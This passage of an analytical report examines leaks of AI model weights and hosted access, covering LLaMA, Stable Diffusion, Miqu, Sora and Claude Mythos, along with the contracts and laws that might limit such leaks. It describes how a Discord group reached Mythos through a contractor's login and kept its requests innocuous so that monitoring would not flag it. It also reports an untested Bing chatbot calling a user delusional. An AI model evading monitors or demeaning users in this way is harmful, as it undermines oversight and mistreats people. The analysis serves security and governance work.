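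The spokesperson defended sharing LLaMA with researchers and said Meta still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The company also began asking websites to remove copies. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, publicized one of these requests and warned users not to upload the weights.

On 20 March, 18 days after the torrent appeared, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's script. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) listed only Presser's page but alleged that most or all of other users' copies of it infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages in the network. Copyright may not protect weights at all, but GitHub did not need to decide that before acting. The notice had no effect on the torrent, because people were sharing it from their own computers rather than through GitHub.

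In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They acknowledged that open models can help researchers find and fix flaws and stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have expected the leak, given how little it had done to prevent one, and said it appeared not to have seriously assessed the risk beforehand.

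The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used against copying, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or on its own machines instead. Meta does not seem to have published any answers, and without them it is hard to say how careless it had been. Six weeks after the senators' questions, it released Llama 2 much more openly. In the announcement, Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. That figure includes requests made after the leak, and Meta did not say how many it had approved.

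### Early copies of Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1

A leak does less damage if the developer is about to publish the model anyway. Stable Diffusion is the earliest example. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI announced a first release for researchers, with Hugging Face hosting the weights for those granted access. The researchers received version 1.3. For the public release on 22 August, Stability AI recommended version 1.4, which had slightly more training.

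Between those dates the model appeared on 4chan, where people used it to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) quotes the original report, from the news site TechCrunch, in which Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate". ActuIA, a French AI magazine, also reported the leak. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives the date as 17 August, a week after the release to researchers. That entry is mainly about the pictures, so the leak itself may have a different date, and its only source is the same TechCrunch story.

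Mostaque's comment is the best evidence that the leak happened, since he had no obvious reason to make one up, but it doesn't show who was responsible. An approved researcher is the most likely source, but people at Stability, Runway, the university and Hugging Face could also have copied the files. The published reports don't include the version number of the leaked files, which would help identify the source because version 1.3 was the one Stability had given to researchers.

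The evidence about Llama 3.1 is weaker still. Meta released its largest version, with 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024. The day before, somebody allegedly leaked it on Hugging Face, and it was also available through 4chan, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. The download was almost 820 gigabytes, which is about right for the real model, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes. AINews (2024), another newsletter, reported on 22 July that test results and Meta's documentation for the model had leaked too.

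Many outsiders could have had the file by then. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported Meta's launch-day announcement that 25 companies would offer Llama 3.1 on their cloud platforms, and at least some of them had presumably received it in advance to prepare. Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) said that the company's early access programme had grown to five times as many partners with this release. But a mistake by somebody at Meta or Hugging Face, such as making a private page public too soon, would explain the leak just as well, so this is only a possible case of release by a partner.

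### Comparing the four leaks

| | Stable Diffusion (2022) | LLaMA (2023) | Miqu (2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Researchers, number unknown | Researchers, number unknown | "A few selected customers" | Partners, number unknown |
| Vetting | Application | Case-by-case approval | Chosen by Mistral | Unknown |
| Marking of copies | None reported | Personal download link | Watermark of unknown kind | None reported |
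| Time from sharing to leak | About a week | About a week | Up to four months | Unknown, but a day before launch |
| Response | Mostaque called it "unfortunate" | Closed the link and sent takedown requests | Asked for attribution | Release went ahead |

The files meant for researchers leaked fastest, within about a week each time. Meta and Stability probably gave the weights to more people than Mistral did, which may partly explain the difference, but there was also more demand for their models. They had advertised the models to the world while refusing them to most people who wanted them, whereas Mistral's customers had an old model that hardly anyone outside knew about.

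Vetting prevented neither the LLaMA leak nor the Miqu leak. An application form can show that someone works at a university or has published papers, but not whether they think the model should be public. Some checks were lighter than Meta's. When Stability AI offered its image generator SDXL 0.9 to researchers in mid-2023, it asked applicants to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and required them to accept its *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement*. Stability AI could see who had agreed to its terms, but many students also have academic addresses.

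People leaked Meta's and Mistral's models even though both companies could, in principle, have traced the leaks. The LLaMA leaker evidently hadn't noticed that the torrent contained a personal link, and the employee who leaked Miqu may not have known about the watermark. A mark deters only people who know it exists and expect trouble if the developer finds it. Neither company announced a penalty, so the next person with a borrowed file had little reason to expect one.

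No one seems to have asked for money. Mensch described the employee in the Miqu case as enthusiastic, and the pull request on Meta's GitHub page described the application process as an unnecessary obstacle. Presser wrote that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. His views help to explain why the model spread so quickly and why strangers made new copies when Meta tried to remove the old ones, but not why llamanon posted the torrent, since Presser wasn't a recipient.

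Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1 leaked days before Stability and Meta planned to publish them, so the companies lost little more than control over the launch. Mistral already had newer models than the one that leaked. Meta had the most to protect with the first LLaMA and responded most forcefully, but neither Meta nor Mistral got its model back.

There seems to be no public record of a later leak of a model file by a partner, even though companies now share unreleased models with many more organizations than they did in 2024. The most likely reason is that most of those organizations get only hosted access. Some leaks may also have gone unnoticed, because a file passed privately between companies attracts much less attention than a torrent on 4chan.

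### The arithmetic of many recipients

A developer can trust every recipient and still be likely to suffer a leak. If each of n recipients independently has probability p of leaking the file, the probability that all of them keep it private is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one recipient leaks the file is roughly the number of recipients times each one's chance of leaking it, as long as the result is small. Ten recipients who each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the file produce a 9.6% chance of a leak. As more recipients are added, the total rises more slowly because it can't pass 100%, but by then the risk is already high.

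| Chance that each recipient leaks the file | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a developer lends a file to 1,000 people and wants to keep the chance of a leak below 5%, each recipient's chance of leaking it must be below about 1 in 19,500. No application form can screen people that precisely. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people had LLaMA by 2 March 2023, but if it was 1,000, a leak would have been more likely than not even if only one applicant in 1,400 was prepared to post the model.

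A developer needs to know how many people can copy its model, not just how many customers have it. Mistral's position looks much safer if we count only customers. If five customers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the total chance of a leak is only 0.5%. But the leaker was an employee, and a company may have many employees who can reach a file on its servers. If 20 people at each of the five customers could copy the model, and each of them had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the total would be 9.5%.

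Some recipients are far more likely to leak a file than others, and one risky recipient can add more risk than dozens of reliable ones. If 99 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 9.4%. Adding a single recipient with a 20% chance raises the total to about 27.5%. Vetting can therefore be worthwhile if it catches the few people who are likely to post the file, even if it can't distinguish a very reliable researcher from a fairly reliable one. It still can't make a large group safe.

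The risk also grows with time. Somebody with a 1% chance of leaking a file in any given month has an 11% chance of doing so within a year. Developers can reduce the risk by having customers delete models they no longer use, although it is hard to check that every copy is gone. Mistral's customers may have had little use for the retrained Llama 2 by January 2024, when better models were available, but at least one still had it.

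The assumption that recipients act independently is unrealistic, and it usually makes the formula overestimate the chance of a leak. Researchers in the same field talk to each other and often share opinions about whether models should be public. If their decisions tend to go the same way, leaks are more likely to cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average p. In the extreme case, 100 people who always act alike are no more likely to leak a file than one person is. But a weakness in the developer's own system, such as a download link that works for anyone who has it, can raise the risk from every recipient at once.

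We can't estimate p from the four leaks, because loans that end without a leak don't make the news. There must have been many such loans. Meta's spokesperson said the company had shared earlier large language models with researchers in the same way. Vice described the LLaMA leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. If both are right, Meta had lent out model files before and the researchers had kept them private.

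## What happens when access leaks but the file does not?

The people who leaked access to OpenAI's Sora in 2024 and those who got into Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 had no file to upload, because both models were hosted. OpenAI shut down the Sora leak after about three hours. The people who got into Mythos still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported on them. In a third case, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India an unreleased OpenAI model, reportedly without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. This was a partner's decision about its own product, which raises different problems from a leak.

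### Sora

Sora makes short videos from written descriptions, and OpenAI let hundreds of artists try it before the public could. On 26 November 2024, some of them, under the name PR-Puppets, opened a Hugging Face page where anyone could use Sora. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported that the group had published access to Sora's API. The page, which did not contain the model, sent each visitor's description to OpenAI's servers and showed the video that came back.

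PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reports that one person who shared the link on X suggested duplicating the page, but had tried this without success. A working duplicate would still have depended on the same servers, so it would not have preserved the model. Visitors had access to Sora for twice the 90 minutes that Shawn Presser needed to make a lasting copy of LLaMA in 2023, but they obtained only some video clips.

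The artists explained themselves in an open letter to OpenAI, addressed to "corporate AI overlords". They wrote that OpenAI had promised to treat them as early testers, creative partners and red teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, but that they had come to believe it wanted them for "art washing", to persuade the public that Sora was a useful tool for artists. Gizmodo quotes their complaint that hundreds of people were doing unpaid testing for a company valued at $150 billion. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports that they also accused OpenAI of stifling creative expression and wanting only good publicity. Quartz reported that they did not oppose using AI in creative work but objected to how OpenAI was running the programme.

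OpenAI rejected the accusations, saying that the artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards, and that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or even use the tool. The artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). This rebuts any suggestion that OpenAI forced people to work, but the artists complained mainly about pay and publicity, and volunteers can still conclude that they are being exploited.

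OpenAI cut off every artist in the programme, including those who were not involved in the protest. It may not have known at first whose access the page was using, or it may have feared that other testers would do the same. TheWrap puts the shutdown on Wednesday morning, but Gizmodo wrote that the tool was available briefly on Tuesday. Gizmodo's account fits better with the three hours that both TheWrap and Quartz report.

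The response shows that a developer can quickly end an access leak once it knows about it. It reveals little about how well OpenAI could have detected the leak on its own, because the artists announced it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to a limited number of organizations. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April. The forum was a Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web confirms both dates. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 20 April, a day before Bloomberg's article. The entry also covers the US government's use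 of Mythos, so the date may come from an earlier story on that subject.

One member of the group had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that purpose. The group used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the new model, helped by details from a data breach at another AI company. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes this part of Bloomberg's story. A commenter there inferred that Anthropic had relied on a general permission for unreleased models and not required a separate one for Mythos. That would explain why the group could use the model once they found it, but Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed it.

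Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. Its members had given Mythos no cybersecurity tasks and had instead asked it to do things like build simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access but can't prove what the group didn't do with the model. For that, the public has only the word of an anonymous source. Bloomberg's wording suggests the source was the contractor, who had good reason to describe the group as harmless. Anthropic could check the claim if it kept records of the group's requests.

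Anthropic said it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". EM360Tech pointed out that the company had confirmed an investigation but not the whole story. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, but it said this at the start of its inquiry, when it may not have had time to find much.

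Anthropic does not seem to have published the outcome. Bloomberg withheld the vendor's name for security reasons. The public therefore does not know when the group lost access, whether it really had reached other unreleased models, or whether the vendor or contractor faced any consequences.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. Having more recipients makes a leak more likely, whether they hold passwords or files. But the group got in through a vendor that was not one of the companies Lindner was counting, so his estimate left out some of the people who could let others in.

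### Microsoft's Bing test in India

Microsoft's position was very different from that of the artists or the contractor. It had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in Bing, Office, Windows and other products, and a few of its teams had access to model weights and code, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Lokmat Times. The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the board's processes date from 2021 and cover powerful models before their "first release or downstream deployment", meaning their use in a product.

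Microsoft was testing a chatbot on Bing users in India by late November 2022, more than two months before it launched in the West. Futurism reported that some of these users complained on Microsoft's support forum about the chatbot's behaviour. According to Fortune (2023), when a user named Gupta talked about sharing screenshots of one conversation, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt" and described Gupta as "either delusional or paranoid".

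It took longer to establish which model was behind the chatbot. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that Microsoft denied this. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Windows Central's summary of that story links the test to the events behind Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

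In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker gave a similar account, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They added that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes their article and says that Microsoft first denied and later confirmed that the test used GPT-4.

Microsoft's confirmation leaves little doubt about which model was tested. It is less clear whether Microsoft broke a binding rule, because neither company seems to have published the board's terms. Microsoft's description of the board suggests that the board should have reviewed the test, since members of the public were using the model in a real product. Microsoft also says that GPT-4 went through the review process, but this could mean a review after the test and before the wider launch.

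A partner's deployment differs from a leak because the partner decides who gets the model and in what form. The users in India could type questions into Microsoft's search engine, but they had no login to pass on and apparently did not know they were trying an unreleased model. OpenAI knew which company was responsible, but it could not necessarily end the test by cancelling a password, because Microsoft had the weights. It would have had to persuade Microsoft to stop or rely on their agreement. The test counts as an unauthorized release if that agreement gave OpenAI or the board a veto, but OpenAI does not seem to have publicly accused Microsoft of breaking it.

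The people at risk were also different. The Discord group chose to use a restricted model, and the main danger was what its members might do to others. In India, Microsoft exposed its own customers to a model that the safety board had not checked. Users there described the chatbot's strange behavior months before its launch in February 2023. When similar problems appeared after the launch, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Semafor criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test or what it had learned.

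### What a developer can take back

Every request to a hosted model must include a credential, such as a password or a long secret key, that identifies the account making the request. If the developer cancels the credential, the next request fails, whether or not the user cooperates. The developer can also set credentials to expire after a few hours or days, so that a stolen key stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft or the developer has forgotten about the account.

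The server also receives every request, so the developer can record what each account asked for and when. After a leak, the developer can use those records to estimate how much harm the outsiders could have done. Meta had no such records of what strangers did with LLaMA on their own computers.

Developers do not always keep detailed records, partly because customers dislike it. GitHub (2026), which offers models from several developers through its Copilot coding assistant, told users that Anthropic's Fable 5 required data retention, unlike its other Claude models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It admitted that the policy had "real costs" for the company's relations with customers.

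A 30-day limit on records also means that a developer who discovers a leak after six weeks has lost the records of the first 12 days. The Discord group is known to have used Mythos Preview for two weeks, which would fit within such a limit, but Anthropic has not said how long it kept records for that model.

Even complete records identify only accounts, not the people using them. If several friends share a contractor's login, the developer may see only one busy contractor. It might notice requests coming from unusual places or at unusual hours, but it won't if everyone goes through the vendor's own systems.

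Once the developer has cut them off, outsiders have no copy to fall back on, so even a late response limits the harm.

### What outlasts revocation

Cancelling a credential doesn't undo what people did with the model before the developer noticed the leak. The Discord group had Mythos for at least 14 days, about 112 times as long as the public had Sora. The group was far smaller, but its members were trying to stay hidden, and the model was much more dangerous. A monitoring system that looks for hacking attempts is unlikely to flag somebody building a simple website. To catch the group, Anthropic would have needed to notice an account using a model it hadn't been assigned, or to block such requests automatically.

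As long as the group's members avoided suspicious requests, they could not make much use of the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. But a state or a criminal gang might risk detection for a few valuable answers, and would not demonstrate its access to a journalist afterwards. The public knows about the Sora and Mythos leaks because the people responsible talked about them. Quieter leaks may have gone unreported, so we can't infer from these two cases how long a typical leak lasts.

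Outsiders may also have access through more than one account. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that collect large numbers of AI accounts, sell unused quotas and create false identities. Some relay customers' requests through accounts that look legitimate. If the developer closes one account, a reseller with hundreds of others can switch to another. These businesses mainly resell access to models already on sale. Restricted models are harder to resell because few accounts can reach them, but a vendor's employee could relay requests for other people in the same way.

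Saved answers also remain useful after users lose access. Gray-market middlemen use them for distillation, which means training another model to imitate the one that produced them. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, and a good one requires a great many answers. A few people building websites for two weeks are unlikely to have collected enough, but a reseller handling thousands of customers' requests might have.

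A single answer from Mythos could matter more. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. If an outsider had obtained a list like Mozilla's before the fixes came out, Firefox users would have remained at risk until the fixes arrived, even if the outsider's access had been cancelled. A follow-up article in Fortune (2026) reported that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may not keep up, which makes even a short leak more serious.

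People can also reuse what they learn from a breach. The group guessed the location of Mythos using details, exposed in an earlier breach, of how Anthropic had set up previous models. Anthropic could change its habits, but hiding a model is weak protection. It is safer to assume that outsiders know where the model is and to check on every request whether the user is allowed to access that particular model.

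The vendor controls some of these checks. After the Mythos report, advisers at the security research firm IANS urged companies to examine their AI vendors more closely (*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026). A developer can cancel a vendor's account at any time, but may need the vendor to report that an employee has left or that a login has gone missing.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

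Two months later, Anthropic had to cut off far more people when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut out all users within hours because it could not reliably check their nationalities in real time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were losing a commercial model.

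Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The shutdown may also have been a very blunt response to a suspected access leak. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reported that a source had told the news site Semafor that the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. The report was unconfirmed, and it concerned a later version of Mythos than the one the Discord group had used.

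Customers could reach the models through other companies' services as well as Anthropic's own servers. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on 12 June and left the other Claude models running. The government lifted its controls on 30 June (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Amazon was still working to restore it on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). That delay did not harm security, but a similar delay in switching a model off would leave it available to the people the developer was trying to exclude.

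Two American companies, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, confirmed that they could still use Mythos Preview after the US order, according to Constantin's (2026) *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites a Bloomberg story. They probably kept access because the order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Anthropic declined to comment.

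That explanation does not account for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which was also in the preview programme but lost its access. If the preview fell outside the order, Anthropic did not have to cut anyone off. It may have removed foreign organizations as a precaution, or ENISA may have been using a newer version. Cisco and Dragos probably employ foreign nationals, so sorting customers by country would not have kept them all from using the preview.

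There is no sign that Anthropic had overlooked these customers, and leaving the preview running may have been legal. But anyone who read that Anthropic had shut down Mythos could easily have believed that nobody was using it. An order to withdraw a model by name may not cover an older version with many of the same abilities. If the aim is to stop people from using those abilities, the developer has to find every version that has them.

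Customers have a similar problem inside their own companies. The bank JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models, heise online reported. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of people using AI. A bank can check its employees' nationality far more easily than a developer can. But if the bank has built a model into its own software, it first has to find out which programs use the model.

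To withdraw a model completely, a developer needs a current list of the versions it still runs, the companies that serve each one, and the accounts that can reach them. The list must include test systems as well as finished products. In April, the Discord group reached Mythos through a vendor's environment, which would not have appeared on a list of the customers Anthropic chose for the preview.

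## What can a contract prevent, and what can it repair?

A written agreement could probably have settled in advance whether Runway was entitled to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5. The people who leaked Miqu and LLaMA did so anonymously, which suggests they knew they had no permission, so another clause might not have stopped them. In such cases, a contract mostly gives the developer a claim against its partner after the leak. People who download the leaked model never signed the contract, so the developer can only pursue them under trade-secret or copyright law, and neither works well once a model has spread.

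Most contracts between AI developers and their partners are private, but two developers publish standard terms for customers who run models on their own machines. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover customers who buy through a cloud company or a reseller, including those who receive the weights. Mistral AI (2026) has a separate set of additional terms for customers who host its products themselves. Cohere publishes a Client License Agreement, which it updated in July 2026. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

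### Ownership and the right to publish

Under Mistral's terms, the company remains "the sole owner" of its models, and customers own only what they develop to customize them. This simple clause works because the customer had no part in making the model. In a joint project, one organization may supply the researchers, another the computers and a third the data, and each may believe it owns the result. An ownership clause for Stable Diffusion would have had to cover every checkpoint, including any that somebody later trained from an earlier one, and account for researchers who changed employers, as Robin Rombach did.

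Even when ownership is settled, joint owners can disagree about publication, so the partners also need to agree on whose written consent a release requires, what licence it will carry and what name it will have. They should set a time limit for refusing consent, since otherwise a partner who prefers to wait can block the release indefinitely. If Stability AI had been entitled to delay any release by 60 days for safety checks, it would have had time to set up its committee, and Runway would have known when it could go ahead. A rule on names would have dealt with the complaint that users would mistake Runway's version for Stability's.

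Such an agreement binds only the partners. It could not have stopped outsiders from building on the earlier, openly licensed versions.

### Confidentiality, employees and subcontractors

Mistral classes the weights it gives customers as "highly confidential". Customers must protect them at least as strictly as their own secrets of similar sensitivity. A small start-up may have hardly any rules for protecting its secrets, so Mistral also sets a minimum of reasonable care. Cohere makes the client "solely responsible" for securing the machines that run Cohere's models.

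The person who leaks a file usually works for the recipient. Mistral AI lets a customer share confidential information only with directors, employees and consultants who need it, and each must have signed a confidentiality agreement at least as strict as Mistral's own. An employee in the same position as the one who leaked Miqu would now have a written duty to keep the model secret. It is not known whether that employee had such a duty in January 2024.

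The employee's agreement is normally with the employer, however, so Mistral might have to rely on the customer to enforce it, and a customer may not want to sue its own staff over another company's file. A developer can avoid this problem by having each person with access sign a promise to the developer, which is practical for 20 engineers but not for a whole company. Signing would also remind people that the rule applies to this particular file, since many employees sign a general confidentiality agreement in their first week and then forget about it.

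Hosted models need a similar rule for logins. Cohere's clients must make sure that no login is "shared between more than one unique User", and they are responsible for any unauthorized use of their logins. Anthropic's contract with the vendor whose contractor let others use Mythos is not public, but if it had a clause like this, the vendor would be responsible even if it knew nothing about the sharing. Subcontracting makes the problem worse, because Anthropic may have a contract with the vendor and the vendor with the contractor, but nobody had one with the contractor's friends on Discord.

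### Copies, audits, leak notices and deletion

Mistral lets customers use its models only on their own infrastructure or a cloud partner's, but its standard terms do not limit the number of copies. An employee could therefore move the weights to another of the company's servers without breaking that rule. Cohere bars use from China, Russia and five other countries, which helps it comply with export laws but doesn't stop copying within a permitted country. A stricter clause would list the machines that may hold the weights and the people who may log in to them. Fewer people would then be able to copy the weights, and a copy on any other machine would clearly breach the contract, although the clause could not physically stop anyone from making one.

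Audits give limited protection against unauthorized releases. Cohere can inspect a client's use of its models on ten days' notice. Mistral gives ten business days' notice to customers it supplies directly and 30 business days (six weeks) to those who buy through a reseller, and it can audit each customer only once a year. A person can delete an unauthorized copy, or move it to a portable disk, in a few minutes. If an audit finds unauthorized use, Mistral may charge more fees or order the customer to destroy the extra copies. These remedies suit a customer that has installed the model on too many servers. They are little help once a file is on 4chan, although an auditor might still work out who had access to it before the leak.

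A customer that discovers a leak must notify Mistral AI immediately, stating when the leak happened, which model it affected and what the customer is doing about it. Customers who host Mistral's products themselves must also report suspected leaks and pay for any reasonable steps Mistral asks them to take to limit the damage. Cohere's agreement does not expressly require customers to report a leak.

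A notice clause is most useful for leaks that nobody has announced. Mistral could learn about Miqu from the internet, but a vendor that noticed strangers using Mythos could have warned Anthropic before Bloomberg did. However, a customer may not know about a leak, or may prefer to keep quiet because reporting it could mean admitting a breach of contract.

When a contract ends, Mistral's customers have seven days to destroy every copy, including customized versions, and certify the deletion. Cohere gives customers five days and requires a certificate only on request. Neither rule requires customers to delete an old model while they are still paying for newer ones. A clause aimed at files like Miqu would need to require this. A customer can also sign a deletion certificate in good faith while copies remain in its automatic backups.

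### What the recipient would owe

A developer can sue a recipient that breaks its promises. Mistral caps its own liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months but does not cap a customer's liability for breaching confidentiality. Cohere likewise caps only its own liability. In principle, then, a customer could owe far more than it paid for the model.

The developer would still have to prove its loss. Mistral could have argued that Miqu reduced sales of Mistral Medium, but it would have needed evidence that particular customers used the free model instead. Mensch's public remark that the model was old would not have helped its case.

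The parties can avoid this argument by agreeing in advance on a sum for any leak, but neither Mistral nor Cohere includes such a clause in its standard terms. French law governs Mistral's contracts, except those with American customers, which are under Californian law. California courts won't enforce a sum that was unreasonable when the parties signed, and French courts can reduce one that is clearly excessive. Even a valid clause can recover only what the recipient is able to pay. It might make a bank more careful, but a graduate student who had signed up for LLaMA could never have paid for the loss of the model.

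Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, wrote that no model creator had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms of use. They think this is because courts might not uphold the terms. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that would give a company something like copyright in material that copyright law leaves free. In 2024, for example, a federal judge in California rejected an attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to use its terms to stop another company from collecting public posts.

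*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) argues that courts should look more closely at the contracts AI companies use to control what their models have learned, because these contracts stand in for property rights that the law has refused to recognize. McCabe does not consider the contracts illegitimate.

Both arguments are stronger against standard terms for a public service than against a confidentiality agreement with a chosen partner. An agreement not to reveal a secret doesn't stop anyone else from building a similar model, and courts have long enforced such agreements for technical information that copyright doesn't cover. A partner that leaked an unreleased model would probably struggle to escape its promise with either argument.

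### Is there copyright in weights?

Copyright would help a developer because it applies even to people who never agreed to a contract. But Henderson and Lemley think model weights are probably not copyrightable in most cases.

Model weights may not qualify for copyright in the United States, where a work needs a human author who controls its creative content. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone who instructs a commissioned artist, and does not treat that person as the author of the picture. Developers choose the training data and methods, but software computes the billions of numbers in the weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer's control over each number is at least as indirect as a user's control over a generated picture.

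The other reason is that weights do a job inside a machine, and nobody reads them for what they express. US copyright does not protect a system or method of operation, however valuable. McCabe traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book that described a bookkeeping system. The author's copyright covered the description, but other people could use the system.

The best counterargument is that courts already protect software in a form that people cannot read. Programmers write source code, which another program converts into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying object code in full infringes copyright, and people who download a leaked model also copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a human wrote, while no human wrote an earlier version of the weights. This seems right for most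 models, but no court appears to have ruled on it. A developer might have a stronger claim if it could show that its staff made detailed creative choices that survive in the final weights.

A developer could also argue that the weights are a compilation of its training data. The developer would need to have selected the data creatively, but most developers gather whatever they can find and filter it automatically. European law has a separate right in databases, but according to the French law firm Dreyfus (2026), a trained model does not qualify for that right or for copyright. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, recommends copyright for an AI system's code and trade secrecy for its weights.

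### Takedown requests

Despite these doubts, a copyright complaint can get a file removed. US law protects a hosting site from liability for its users' uploads if it removes material promptly after receiving a valid notice. The site does not have to decide whether the complaint is correct, and removing the file is the safer choice. Meta's complaint to GitHub about LLaMA succeeded this way.

The person who uploaded the file can object. The site may then restore it after 10 to 14 business days, unless the developer has gone to court. In court, the developer would have to defend its copyright, and a defeat could weaken every later notice it sent. A company that knowingly makes a false claim in a notice may also have to pay damages. Most people who repost a leaked model probably don't want to identify themselves in a legal dispute, so weak notices often succeed. But Runway was a named company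 with a claim of its own, and could easily have objected to a notice from Stability.

US law has no equivalent procedure for trade secrets. A developer can ask a site to remove a secret, and many sites will agree, but a site that refuses does not lose any special protection.

### Trade secrets and the DVD case

Weights fit the definition of a trade secret well. Under California's law, which is similar to most other states' laws, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. It doesn't need to have a human author or express anything. A person who discloses it in breach of a duty of secrecy is liable, and so is someone who acquires it knowing that another person obtained it improperly.

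The requirement of reasonable efforts gives a developer another reason to use the contract terms above, even if they wouldn't stop a determined leaker. Without them, it might have no trade secret to protect. Arthur Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed the Miqu model "quite openly" would have made it harder for the company to argue in court that it had made reasonable efforts to keep the model secret.

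Selling access to a model does not necessarily reveal the technology behind it. The Discord group's access to Mythos, for example, did not reveal the model's weights. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) discusses how companies can sell AI products to the public while keeping the underlying technology secret.

The closest precedent for a weight leak is a case about DVDs. Film studios scrambled their discs with a system called CSS. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, gave each player manufacturer a different master key and required all of them to keep the technology confidential. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS, which could unscramble the discs, appeared online. It contained the key of one licensee, Xing Technology, so the association could tell that someone had reverse-engineered Xing's player.

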